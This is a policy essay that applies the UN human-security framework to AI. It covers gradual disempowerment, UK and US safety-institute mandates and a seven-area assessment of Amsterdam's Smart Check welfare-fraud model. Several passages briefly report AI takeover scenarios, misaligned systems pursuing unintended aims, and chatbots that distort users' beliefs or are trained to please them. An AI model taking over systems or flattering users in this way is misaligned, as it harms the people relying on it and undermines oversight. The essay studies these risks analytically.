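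A defender of human security can rightly reply that eight billion deaths are reason enough to prevent extinction. That is less helpful to a government deciding whether to build a refuge where 5,000 people could survive a pandemic and start again. The refuge is worth about as much as any other programme that saves 5,000 lives if only living people count, but it could be worth more than everything else in the budget to someone who also cares about all the generations that might follow.

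### Can humanity or a state be the thing at risk?

The Copenhagen School, a group of scholars around Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver, studies how issues come to count as security matters. In its theory of securitisation, this happens when someone presents an issue as a threat to the survival of a referent and asks for exceptional measures, and an audience accepts the claim. The referent can be anything that people can persuade an audience to protect.

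*Macrosecuritization and Security Constellations* (Buzan and Wæver, 2009) summarises the school's explanation of why security claims are usually made on behalf of a state or another political group. Such groups easily come to see one another as threats, while people who speak for individuals, or for the whole international system, struggle to find an audience. A government can win emergency powers by pointing to a hostile neighbour, but a woman whose disability claim has been refused cannot, and humanity as a whole has no rival group to point to.

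This theory and human security could both be right, because the theory explains which claims succeed, while human security is a view about which claims deserve to. But Buzan also rejected human security itself. *Critical human security studies* (Newman, 2010) notes that human security arguments privilege the individual as the referent. Buzan had objected in 2004 that this reduces all possible referents to one. It excludes the claims of groups and of non-human things such as the environment.

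Suppose that over three centuries people came to prefer the company of AI systems, stopped having children, and grew old in the machines' good care. Nobody would die early, go hungry or live in fear. Humanity would go extinct, but an assessment based on the seven areas would find little or no loss. Anyone who calls that a catastrophe is treating humanity as something to protect in its own right.

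A defender of human security can reply that people care about things that outlast them, such as a language or a family, and that community security can cover these. But the people in this example did not mind, so a strict defender would have to say that nothing had gone wrong. That position is consistent, though many people will find it hard to accept.

The loss of a political order is easier to describe as a loss to people. If a foreign government used AI to take over a small democracy without hurting anyone, the citizens would lose the power to choose their rulers, which is a loss of political security. If it did the same to a brutal dictatorship, the people living there might lose very little. This distinction is one of the better reasons for focusing on people, though someone who thinks both states had an equal right to survive will object to it.

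Treating humanity as the thing to be protected has dangers too. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, point out that ideas of humanity have historically excluded some people, and warn that a global elite could pursue its own interests in humanity's name. Their most dramatic example of uncritical security thinking is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which they say leads to global surveillance and pre-emptive policing.

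A focus on people gives some protection against justifying extreme measures in the name of survival. For example, someone might propose monitoring every home computer in case one is used to design a virus. If the assessment considers only human survival, almost any amount of monitoring looks worthwhile. In an assessment focused on people, the monitoring is itself a loss of political security, so its supporters have to show that the reduction in risk outweighs that loss.

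### Deterrence and stolen models

Some protection against catastrophe comes mainly from states. A government deters an attack by threatening to retaliate, and citizens cannot buy that protection individually. Protecting model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained AI model, may also depend on states. A thief who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere and remove its safeguards. A company may be unable to keep out a foreign intelligence service without its government's help.

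Human security is compatible with all of this, because the one providing security need not be the one being protected. The UN's 2012 resolution says that human security does not replace state security. A state guards model weights to protect people, much as a hospital stores vaccines to protect them.

Human security and national security approaches differ in what they aim to protect. If terrorists stole a model that could help them make a biological weapon, people everywhere would be less safe. If a friendly government stole the same model to catch up economically, the country that built it would lose an advantage, but it is not obvious that anyone would be less secure. A national security official might treat the two thefts as equally serious.

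Deterrence causes a deeper conflict, because nuclear deterrence protects one population by threatening to kill another, while human security is concerned with the safety of both. Sears warned that a national security approach could even make threats to human survival worse. For example, two rival states might each rush to deploy dangerous AI systems to deter the other, and each could believe it was more secure while people in both became less safe. In *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, Lewis-Jones (2025) presents existential security as an alternative to the national security approach.

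The seven areas describe what people would lose if deterrence failed, but they don't show how likely that is. Judging the likelihood requires facts about arsenals, alliances and intentions.

### Two ways for small harms to add up

Everyday and catastrophic harms can share a framework even if they are unrelated. But if everyday harms could cause catastrophic ones, anyone worried about catastrophe would also have a reason to track everyday harms.

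*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts decisive risks with accumulative ones. A decisive risk involves one abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. In an accumulative risk, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Unstable markets crash, riots break out, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

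Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose a country can survive an eight-week blackout if people have savings, trust official instructions and help their neighbours, and that losing any one of these lowers that limit by two weeks. The country could still survive a three-week blackout after losing two of them, when the limit is four weeks, but would collapse after losing all three, when the limit is two. Savings belong under economic security, trust in officials under political security and help between neighbours under community security, so an assessment of everyday harm would also measure how well the country could cope with a disaster.

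*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a process that needs no triggering event. It argues that economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, pay for labour makes up about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending about 70%. If AI systems did most of the work, a government could fund itself by taxing AI profits and would have less reason to please its citizens, like some governments funded by oil revenue. An automated army would also be less likely than human soldiers to refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

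Repairing one part of the system can weaken another. For example, if the state pays everyone an income to replace lost wages, people can eat, but they then rely on a state that no longer needs them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute from relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI systems outcompete them for land and energy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a flowchart of such a process, from lost jobs to people who cannot afford to survive. Assessments of economic and food security would detect this, though perhaps too late. In relative disempowerment, people stay prosperous but lose their influence, which an assessment based on the seven areas could easily miss.

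Relative disempowerment can still count as a loss of human security, because human security requires some confidence that today's opportunities will last. People have little basis for that confidence if they live well only because a system they cannot influence keeps providing for them.

Matthew Barnett, commenting on a forum post about the paper by Kulveit, suggests that a peaceful loss of relative power could be good. He compares it to the aristocracy's declining influence during the industrial revolution. But former aristocrats could still use the courts and take part in politics. The dispute is over whether people would keep any comparable protection in an economy run by AI.

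### Is it happening?

Both accounts explain how small harms could add up to a catastrophe, but there is little evidence that this is happening. We have decent evidence of some everyday harms, such as wrongful arrests after false facial recognition matches. There is much less evidence that such harms leave a country less able to cope with a shock, and nobody has shown that any resulting collapse would be permanent.

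Kasirzadeh calls her scenario a thought experiment and wants researchers to test the hypothesis with simulations. She considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without lasting effect on humanity as a whole, and replies that the modern world is far more connected, citing how Covid-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread around the world, but it offers little evidence of irreversible collapse, since societies survived it and the same connections also helped distribute vaccines.

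Besides the attack on three continents' power grids, the scenario includes pathogens that people have designed with AI. Either could be a disaster even in a healthy society, so we can't tell from the scenario how much the everyday harms contribute.

Some of the most relevant data on disempowerment come from chatbot conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, looking for ones that could distort users' beliefs or lead them to hand over value judgements and personal decisions. Two of the researchers also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. In some conversations, Claude wrote romantic messages that users apparently sent word for word, and a few users later regretted it.

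The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, although the mix of people giving ratings may have changed. Users approved of these cases more often than average, so a company that trains its models to please users could make the problem worse.

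None of this measures people's influence over governments or economies. Sharma and colleagues describe the scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* as more permanent and structural than what they studied. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic means of ever restoring it. Dependence alone does not meet that test, since a man who lets Claude write his love letters, for example, can stop.

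Kulveit and colleagues propose more direct measures, including AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, and how much money those systems spend unsupervised. Even with such figures, nobody would know what level is dangerous. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, and lists finding its tipping points as a research priority.

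Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both theories include only feedback that makes matters worse. In the blackout example, people who had lost their savings might elect a government that restored them, and the country would regain two weeks. Workers have also resisted new technology, as when English textile workers smashed machines in 1811–12 and the Writers Guild of America demanded rules on AI in 2023. Jedlička also expects Europe, the United States and China to adopt AI at different speeds, which makes a uniform worldwide loss of influence less likely. But he thinks resistance to AI could itself lead to serious conflict. Kulveit and colleagues do consider protest, but fear that governments could use AI to predict and suppress it.

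Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* challenges the economic step. If people stop earning wages, income will go to the owners of capital, who by default are people. Davidson therefore expects power to end up with a small group, unless AI systems are misaligned, pursuing aims their developers did not intend. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He also argues that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. He calls these rough notes, but he is right to ask who would own the machines.

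In terms of human security, this disagreement is smaller than it looks. If fifty people owned nearly everything, the other eight billion could be almost as insecure as if humanity had lost control to machines, because they would depend on owners they could not influence.

An assessor can justify recording everyday harm without either theory. A woman who loses her home after a wrongful refusal is harmed even if her loss brings civilisation no closer to collapse. If assessors counted such harms only as steps towards a catastrophe, they would probably give the least weight to the people with the least power, whose troubles are the least likely to bring down a market or a government.

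## Why do governments and AI companies assess catastrophe separately?

The teams that test the most capable AI models rarely examine harms such as a claimant losing their home. Governments and companies mostly give catastrophe its own staff, rules and tests, and leave everyday harm to others. Anthropic, for example, has one policy for catastrophic risks and a separate harm framework for the team that writes its rules for users. Much of this separation makes sense. It becomes a problem when nobody takes on the everyday harms, or when the people working on catastrophe come to protect a government or an industry more than the public.

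### The case for a separate team

Some catastrophic dangers depend mostly on what a model can do, so testers can look for them before release. For example, they can put a model in a simulated network and see whether it takes it over. Wrongful refusals of benefits are harder to test for in advance because they depend on the office that uses the model.

The tests also need rare expertise and some secrecy. Few people know enough about both viruses and language models to judge whether a chatbot's answer would help someone make a weapon, and publishing the test questions with correct answers would itself be dangerous. It is usually better to publish tests of a benefits system, however, because claimants and their advisers are often the first to notice problems.

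*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) gives a technical reason for dividing the work. If noise garbles a message, the recipient can detect the damage with a checksum, a short code calculated from the text. But an attacker who changes the message can also calculate a new checksum, so detecting deliberate changes requires a secret key. Accidents and attacks therefore require different tools, and often different experts.

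This is a good argument for specialists, but it supports separating accidents from attacks, not large harms from small ones. Lin and colleagues class both a biased medical system and a superhuman AI that pursues the wrong goals as safety problems. They also point out that each kind of failure can cause the other, as when someone hacks a self-driving car and it crashes.

A stronger argument for separate assessment is that nobody can learn from a catastrophe by trial and error. A welfare office can correct a faulty system and pay people what it owes them, but an engineered pandemic may leave no chance to do better next time.

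A separate budget also protects work on catastrophic risks, which a shared team would tend to neglect. Suppose twenty people handle every kind of AI harm and receive 300 complaints a week, all from real people and some with a journalist asking questions. Since nobody complains about a pandemic that hasn't happened, the team would reasonably spend its time on the complaints and postpone the biological tests.

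Finally, everyday harms often have a regulator already. A dismissed worker can turn to labour law, a cheated customer to consumer law and a patient whose records leak to data protection law, whether or not AI was involved. American lawyers call such laws "generally applicable". LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* explains that the term is supposed to mean laws that don't single out AI, so California's SB 53 would probably not qualify. Before laws like SB 53, hardly any regulator had the job of checking whether a new model could help someone build a weapon.

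The law protects people less than this last argument implies. A claimant can use it only if she knows that it applies to her, suspects that the software made a mistake and can afford to appeal. Some American proposals would override state AI laws but spare generally applicable ones, and LawAI warns that it is often hard to tell which laws would survive. Outside rich countries, people may have little legal protection. Segun and colleagues cite the Global Index on Responsible AI, which found that most countries lack the means to protect human rights that AI puts at risk.

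### From safety to security

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

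In the same announcement, Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change". The two statements are consistent only if the institute was already doing little about bias. A critic quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* objected that the government had earlier promised to use the institute to tackle a wider range of harms to people and society.

Ten days later, Kyle (2025) defended the division of labour in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons technology committee. He wrote that his own department was dealing with bias by funding technical and social remedies for discrimination and through its work on AI assurance, which is meant to ensure that organisations adopt AI responsibly. That was a fair answer in 2025, but in July 2026 the government announced that it would scrap the department and redistribute its functions, as MLex's *UK shifts AI policy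 in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) reports. The institute moved to the Cabinet Office, and whether Kyle's answer still holds depends on whoever took over the department's other work.

The United States made a similar change on 3 June 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its evaluations were to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The table compares the two mandates with a presidential order from June 2026 that set up a further test for new models.

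| Harm | UK institute | CAISI | 2026 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Named | Named | The only abilities tested |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Named | Named | Not tested |
| Fraud | Named | Not named | Not tested |
| Child sexual abuse images | Named | Not named | Not tested |
| Bias | Excluded | Not named | Not tested |

The British institute's remit covers harms caused by a criminal or an enemy, whether catastrophic or everyday. It kept fraud and child sexual abuse, which hurt people one at a time, as well as biological attacks. A woman who sent her rent money to someone imitating her son's voice is therefore within the remit, but a neighbour whose claim was refused by an unreliable benefits system has no obvious place in it.

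Germany has not settled the question. According to LawAI, a decision by the country's National Security Council on a planned AI institute seems to refer mainly to cybersecurity. But the first version of the institute is to cover both security, through the federal cybersecurity office, and safety, through the agency that regulates telecoms and energy networks. A junior minister has since suggested that the institute could broaden. An arrangement like this could keep the specialists separate and still give them one place to report their findings.

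### Thirty days before release

President Trump began his second term by cancelling President Biden's order that had required leading AI companies to share safety test results with the government, according to *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026). In June 2026, Trump signed an order that gave the government a different way to look at new models early.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners, and the government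 can help choose those partners. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a compulsory licence.

Part of the order could protect ordinary people. It mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the organisations that should get better cyber defence tools, and a patient is safer if her hospital can repair its software before an attacker finds the flaw. But the order would not cover a model that was very good at designing biological viruses and poor at hacking, or a chatbot that made its users ill.

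In practice the arrangement soon looked less voluntary. The Brennan Center (2026), which works on law and democracy, says a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came less than two weeks after the order. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under government pressure, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a few organisations the government had vetted.

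Critics on both the left and the right argue that the framework is not voluntary in practice. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, describes it as voluntary "in name only". *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, describes the result as an involuntary system of licensing or prior approval.

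The public cannot check this because the framework is secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finalised it in August and had not released it a month later. A nonprofit sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* says officials then declined to hand over the key ones.

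A detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help an attacker, so secrecy about the tests is easy to defend. Secrecy about the rules is much harder to justify. Conner notes that it is unclear even which models the framework covers, and publishing that information would help a hacker very little.

### Whose security?

Officials who start by protecting people from attack may end up protecting their country's lead over other countries. CAISI's mandate already includes some protection of America's lead. Besides evaluating models, the centre is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and help ensure American dominance of international AI standards. Suppose Ghana required companies to show that their chatbots respond safely to suicidal users in Twi, a language millions of Ghanaians speak. The rule would make those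 users safer, but an American official with this mandate might see it mainly as a burden on American firms.

The British mandate focuses more on individuals, since Kyle spoke of protecting citizens and the institute studies crimes that hurt them individually. But it doesn't cover harm done by the state itself, such as when Detroit police used facial recognition to look for a criminal and arrested Robert Williams on a false match.

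People in poorer countries have even less influence over these mandates. After the first AI safety summit in 2023, institutes opened in North America, Europe and Asia, but not in Africa. Segun and colleagues warn that if powerful states concentrate on the technical side of AI safety, the world may overlook AI's social and economic effects, to which Africa is more exposed. Their five-point plan starts with a policy to protect the human rights of the people most vulnerable to those effects, followed by an African AI safety institute. It also includes public education about AI and a yearly African Union forum on safety and security.

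They don't reject work on catastrophe. They call the risks of frontier models universal, though unequally distributed, and their definition of AI safety covers serious threats to the security of humanity and the environment. An institute like this would assess catastrophic and everyday harm together. It might have to, because a country with ten AI specialists can't easily staff two separate teams. The plan comes from researchers and practitioners, though, not from a survey of what Africans want.

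*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) gives another view of priorities, based on news coverage. The researchers collected English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 and used the language model GPT-4o to summarise the negative effects of AI described in them. This produced 47,731 effects from 16,312 articles in 27 countries. Societal risks were the most common, followed by risks to legal rights, harmful content, effects on people's thinking, existential risks and environmental risks.

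Existential risk therefore came fifth out of six, far below its place in a frontier framework. But the ranking only reflects what journalists wrote about in English, so the sample excluded outlets such as Hausa radio stations and Hindi newspapers. The researchers also retrieved only about a quarter of the articles they had selected, partly because of paywalls. Environmental harm may have come last because a data centre's exhaust is less newsworthy than a deepfake, not because people who live near data centres are less concerned about it.

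### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Critics of AI companies often argue that warnings about extinction distract from the people AI is already hurting. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three preregistered survey experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw headlines presenting AI as a catastrophic risk. Others saw headlines about immediate harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits.

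The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about the immediate harms to begin with. If the critics mean that ordinary readers can't keep both dangers in mind, these results are strong evidence against them. However, reading some headlines in a survey is not the same as years of news coverage.

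People can worry about two risks at once, but money and staff time that an institute spends on one can't also be spent on the other. Suppose an institute has 100 researchers, 20 of whom study bias. If it hires another 100 to work on weapons, the share studying bias falls from 20% to 10%, but there are still 20 of them. If it moves those 20 to weapons instead, nobody is left studying bias. Public opinion could be the same in both cases.

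Britain's institute could stop working on bias without anyone in the country caring less about it. Kyle wrote that the change matched what the public expected of such an organisation. The experiments don't contradict him directly, since fraud and child sexual abuse are also immediate harms, but they give no reason to think that people wanted less work on discrimination. A researcher would need the institute's spending and staff numbers by subject, from before and after the change, to find out whether work on catastrophe has displaced work on everyday harm.

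### When everyday harms become security threats

Advocates of human security deliberately describe everyday harms as security threats. Newman explains that they want to make neglected problems such as hunger and disease more urgent, so that governments will spend more on them. But he also quotes the Copenhagen School's warning that securitisation can mean "actions outside the normal bounds of political procedure" and damage civil liberties. He adds that supporters of human security have often been oblivious to this hazard.

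The response to AI voice fraud could depend on who takes charge of it. If a government treats the fraud as a consumer problem, it can make banks delay unusual payments and refund victims. If it treats the fraud as a security threat, the police may ask to scan calls and store people's voices. The scanning might catch more criminals, but the state could later search the stored voices for protesters or migrants without papers. The British institute's criminal misuse team works with the Home Office, which is responsible for both immigration and policing, though the government has not announced anything like a voice database.

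A state can both protect and threaten its citizens, as UNDP recognised in 1994 when it listed torture by the state as a threat. Newman argues that the UN later overlooked this. The 2012 resolution gives governments the main responsibility for their citizens' survival and dignity, but omits the possibility that citizens may need protection from their own government.

African governments face a different form of the same problem. Segun and colleagues want African countries to have more control over their own technology, and worry about dependence on American and Chinese companies. Their worry is reasonable, because a foreign supplier can raise its prices or cut off a hospital. But they also cite a report that Nigeria's government sought access to Twitter's systems to delete posts it disliked. More national control would have made that easier. An African institute would need enough independence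 to criticise African governments as well as foreign companies.

America's 2026 measures fit the pattern of securitisation quite well. Officials pointed to a threat to the nation, and an order cut off foreigners' access to a model almost overnight. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* treats the order as part of governing through broad executive discretion, and Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes case-by-case interventions without clear rules. The threat was real, since models were becoming very good at breaking into networks. That was a reason to act quickly, but not to leave a company or its customers uncertain about the rules. Eric Sears of the MacArthur Foundation, which funds work in this field, had warned that geopolitical instability could sweep aside rules meant to protect rights.

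The safest course is to use the seven areas to find harms and to use ordinary law to deal with them. A wrongly refused claimant needs a quick appeal and her money. Calling her loss a security threat may help her get both, but she could end up worse off if it leads the office to monitor claimants more closely.

### A concept in retreat

Human security may no longer have the political support to change any of these mandates. Attuquayefio and Mireku (2026), in *Human Security in Retreat*, argue that governments are returning to *Realpolitik*, the pursuit of state power and practical advantage with little regard for ideals. They point to the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, where they think governments have put state security above protecting civilians, and to nationalist politics in rich countries. The United States has dismantled its aid agency and left international bodies, while European governments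 have moved money from aid to defence. As a result, African countries including Mozambique, Nigeria and South Africa have lost public health funding.

Their study draws on existing literature, so it is better at describing a trend than measuring one. Newman wrote in 2016 that human security had already become feeble in practice, because governments adopted the language without changing much of what they did. Some of the retreat may therefore be governments dropping words that had little effect on their policies.

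For AI, losing the aid may matter more than losing the language. A health ministry that can no longer pay for clinics is unlikely to pay someone to check how chatbots answer patients in local languages. It may also be more tempted to replace nurses with chatbots, which would make an assessment more necessary.

The retreat from human security at the UN does less damage to the list of seven areas itself. Even Britain's Ministry of Defence still recommends the list to staff who assess AI. A city council that wants to know how its benefits software affects claimants can use the list before human security regains support at the UN, as long as the council can spare the staff and see the case files.

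## What would a seven-area assessment of one AI system look like?

Amsterdam built, tested and abandoned a model called Smart Check, which selected welfare applications for investigation. It is a good system on which to try the seven areas because the city has released unusually full records of it. Nobody assessed it this way at the time, so the assessment below is a reconstruction from published facts.

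### How Smart Check worked

Dutch officials had reason to be careful. The national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*. Officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Rotterdam later suspended a welfare-fraud model that was biased against women, parents and people whose first language was not Dutch. In the United States, Michigan falsely accused 40,000 people of unemployment fraud.

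In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model meant to take over caseworkers' first screening of welfare applications, hoping to investigate fewer people. A caseworker reads every application and passes suspicious ones to an investigator, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit her home unannounced. Her payments may be late in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city projected that using the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

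Smart Check gave each application a risk score based on 15 characteristics, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of addresses on file. It flagged any application that scored above 0.56, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Smart Check was an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that lets staff see how each characteristic affected a score. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in a national list of government software, says that one employee would check each flagged application, a second would investigate and a third would decide.

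The model learned from 3,400 earlier investigations. City staff had labelled more than half of the training cases as worth investigating, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The training data therefore made problems look far more common than they were. The city also admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation.

### Three ways to count a wrongful flag

The table uses Lighthouse's percentages for the first version of the model, scaled to 1,000 applicants in each group.

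| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants the model flagged | 530 | 346 |
| Applicants it flagged wrongly | 177 | 137 |
| Applicants who needed no investigation | 403 | 530 |
| Wrongful flags as a share of all applicants (false positive share) | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongful flags as a share of all flags (false discovery rate) | 33.3% | 39.6% |
| Wrongful flags as a share of those who needed no investigation (false positive rate) | 43.9% | 25.9% |

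The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The model was about 30% more likely to flag a non-Dutch applicant wrongly by that measure. The false discovery rate, however, was higher for Dutch applicants, meaning that a flag on one of them was more often a mistake. The developers could not equalise all these measures at once because the two groups differed in how many files seemed to need investigation, and that difference itself depended on the judgement of city staff.

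To correct the bias, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to applicants with non-Western nationalities and more to those with Western ones. Among the other cases, they did the opposite. This weakened the link between nationality and problem files in the data. The false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants became almost equal, but the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

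In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. Investigations increased, and the model was no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that needed investigating. The bias also changed direction, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would have fixed the excess flags, but has no such simple explanation for the reversal. Chance may have played a part. If the model had wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, for example, the 22% gap would amount to only 18 people.

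The comparison with caseworkers is also uncertain. The Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse write that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening. If Lighthouse are right, the city had to compare the pilot with caseworkers' results from an earlier period.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias". The project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. The city went back to its caseworkers, who themselves wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

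### Who was insecure before the software?

The United Nations' *Human Security Handbook* (2016) provides a procedure for using the seven areas, with blank tables that have a row for each. Users map people's needs and abilities, plan and carry out a response with them, and then assess the result. UNDP's *Integrating Human Security in a Poly-Risk World to Build Resilience* (2025) describes a newer version with much the same steps, which UNDP published in full as its *Methodology for Mainstreaming Human Security in Poly-Risk Contexts* (2026). Officials in Bangladesh and Nepal helped check whether the newer version was feasible, according to UNDP's *Integrating Human Security in Development Programming for Building Resilience*. Both methods are for development programmes, such as preparing a district for floods, but a city can follow the same steps before it buys or builds software.

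An assessor would start by looking at the applicants' lives. Advocates for Amsterdam's welfare recipients complained that benefits had not kept up with the cost of living, that people had to document every change in their circumstances, and that the city distrusted them. The assessor would then ask which applicants were least able to cope with a delay or a mistake, such as parents, people in debt and people who read little Dutch.

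One of the 15 characteristics was the number of addresses an applicant had on file. If having more addresses raised the score, a woman who had moved repeatedly to escape a violent partner would have been more likely to face an investigator. Nobody has shown that this happened, but the journalists invented an applicant to see how the model would score them, and the city could have tested this case the same way.

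The assessor would also have to examine the caseworkers, since they were the alternative to the model. Amsterdam tested both its staff and its model for bias, which few governments do before introducing such a system.

### The committee that objected

From autumn 2021, Amsterdam consulted the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients, advocates and others. The committee's feedback led the city to use fewer characteristics and to drop age. In March 2022 the committee wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It called the algorithm "disproportionate" because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent.

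Some arithmetic supports the committee. Three percent of 1,600 applications is 48. A model that caught all 48 but wrongly flagged a tenth of the rest would send 155 honest applicants to investigators, more than three for every fraudulent one. The city was also looking for innocent mistakes, so more than 48 files may have deserved review, but such mistakes are a weaker reason to search someone's home.

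The city went ahead. Open Research Amsterdam, a website with research about the city, lists Smart Check as an example of citizen participation and describes the committee's input as valuable. That input did change the model, but the committee had no say in whether the city should use one. Under the UN method, the people affected help decide which insecurities a programme addresses, so the city should have considered the committee's objection before discussing variables.

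The handbook does not give such a committee a veto, and it warns officials to ask who represents "the people". The committee's fifteen members could not speak for the city's roughly 35,000 welfare recipients, some of whom might have welcomed a model that spared them a home visit. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought fear of another scandal had made agreement impossible. As a reasonable compromise, the city could have answered the objection publicly and let the elected city council vote. Instead, council members learned of the project in March 2023, the month the city planned to start the pilot.

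### Filling in the seven areas

The table lists what a person could lose if Smart Check wrongly flagged her. It includes an eighth row for losses that fit none of the seven areas.

| Area | Possible loss | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | Late payments, missed rent, debt | Investigations can delay payments; no count for the pilot |
| Food | Less to eat while waiting for money | None published |
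| Health | Stress, sometimes trauma | Reports about other welfare investigations |
| Environmental | None | A model with 15 inputs needs little electricity |
| Personal | None found | A home visit is intrusive but not violent |
| Community | A higher risk for some groups than others | The bias tests |
| Political | None found | No sign that the city targeted its critics |
| Other | Privacy | Investigators can examine bank records and enter homes |

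The economic, food and health rows describe one chain of events. If an investigation delays a mother's first payment by three weeks, she may miss her rent, eat less so that her children can eat, and sleep badly. The United Nations calls this a domino effect and recommends acting where several insecurities meet, which in this case is the late payment.

The city could therefore protect applicants by guaranteeing them an advance on their benefit during any investigation. It would lose some money on advances it could not recover from people without a valid claim. But the guarantee would help everyone who faced a needless investigation, regardless of their group or whether a model or a caseworker had flagged them. The bias tests could not lead to this idea, because they measured how often each group faced wrongful investigations, not how much harm each investigation caused.

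Empowerment would mean equipping applicants to defend themselves. The city could tell each applicant which characteristics raised her score, since this type of model makes that possible, and pay for an independent adviser. A right of appeal alone may achieve less than officials hope. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* reports research in which a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in AI. The researchers recommend involving vulnerable groups while developers are still designing the system.

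Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, suggested building a different algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. It would also need safeguards, because it too would search personal records. But a mistake would usually lead to an unnecessary letter rather than a visit from an investigator.

Monitoring should start on the first day. The UN handbook calls for a short assessment within six months of a programme's end, which is too late for someone whose rent is due. Amsterdam could have followed a random sample of applicants, both flagged and unflagged, and recorded how long they waited for money and what they went without.

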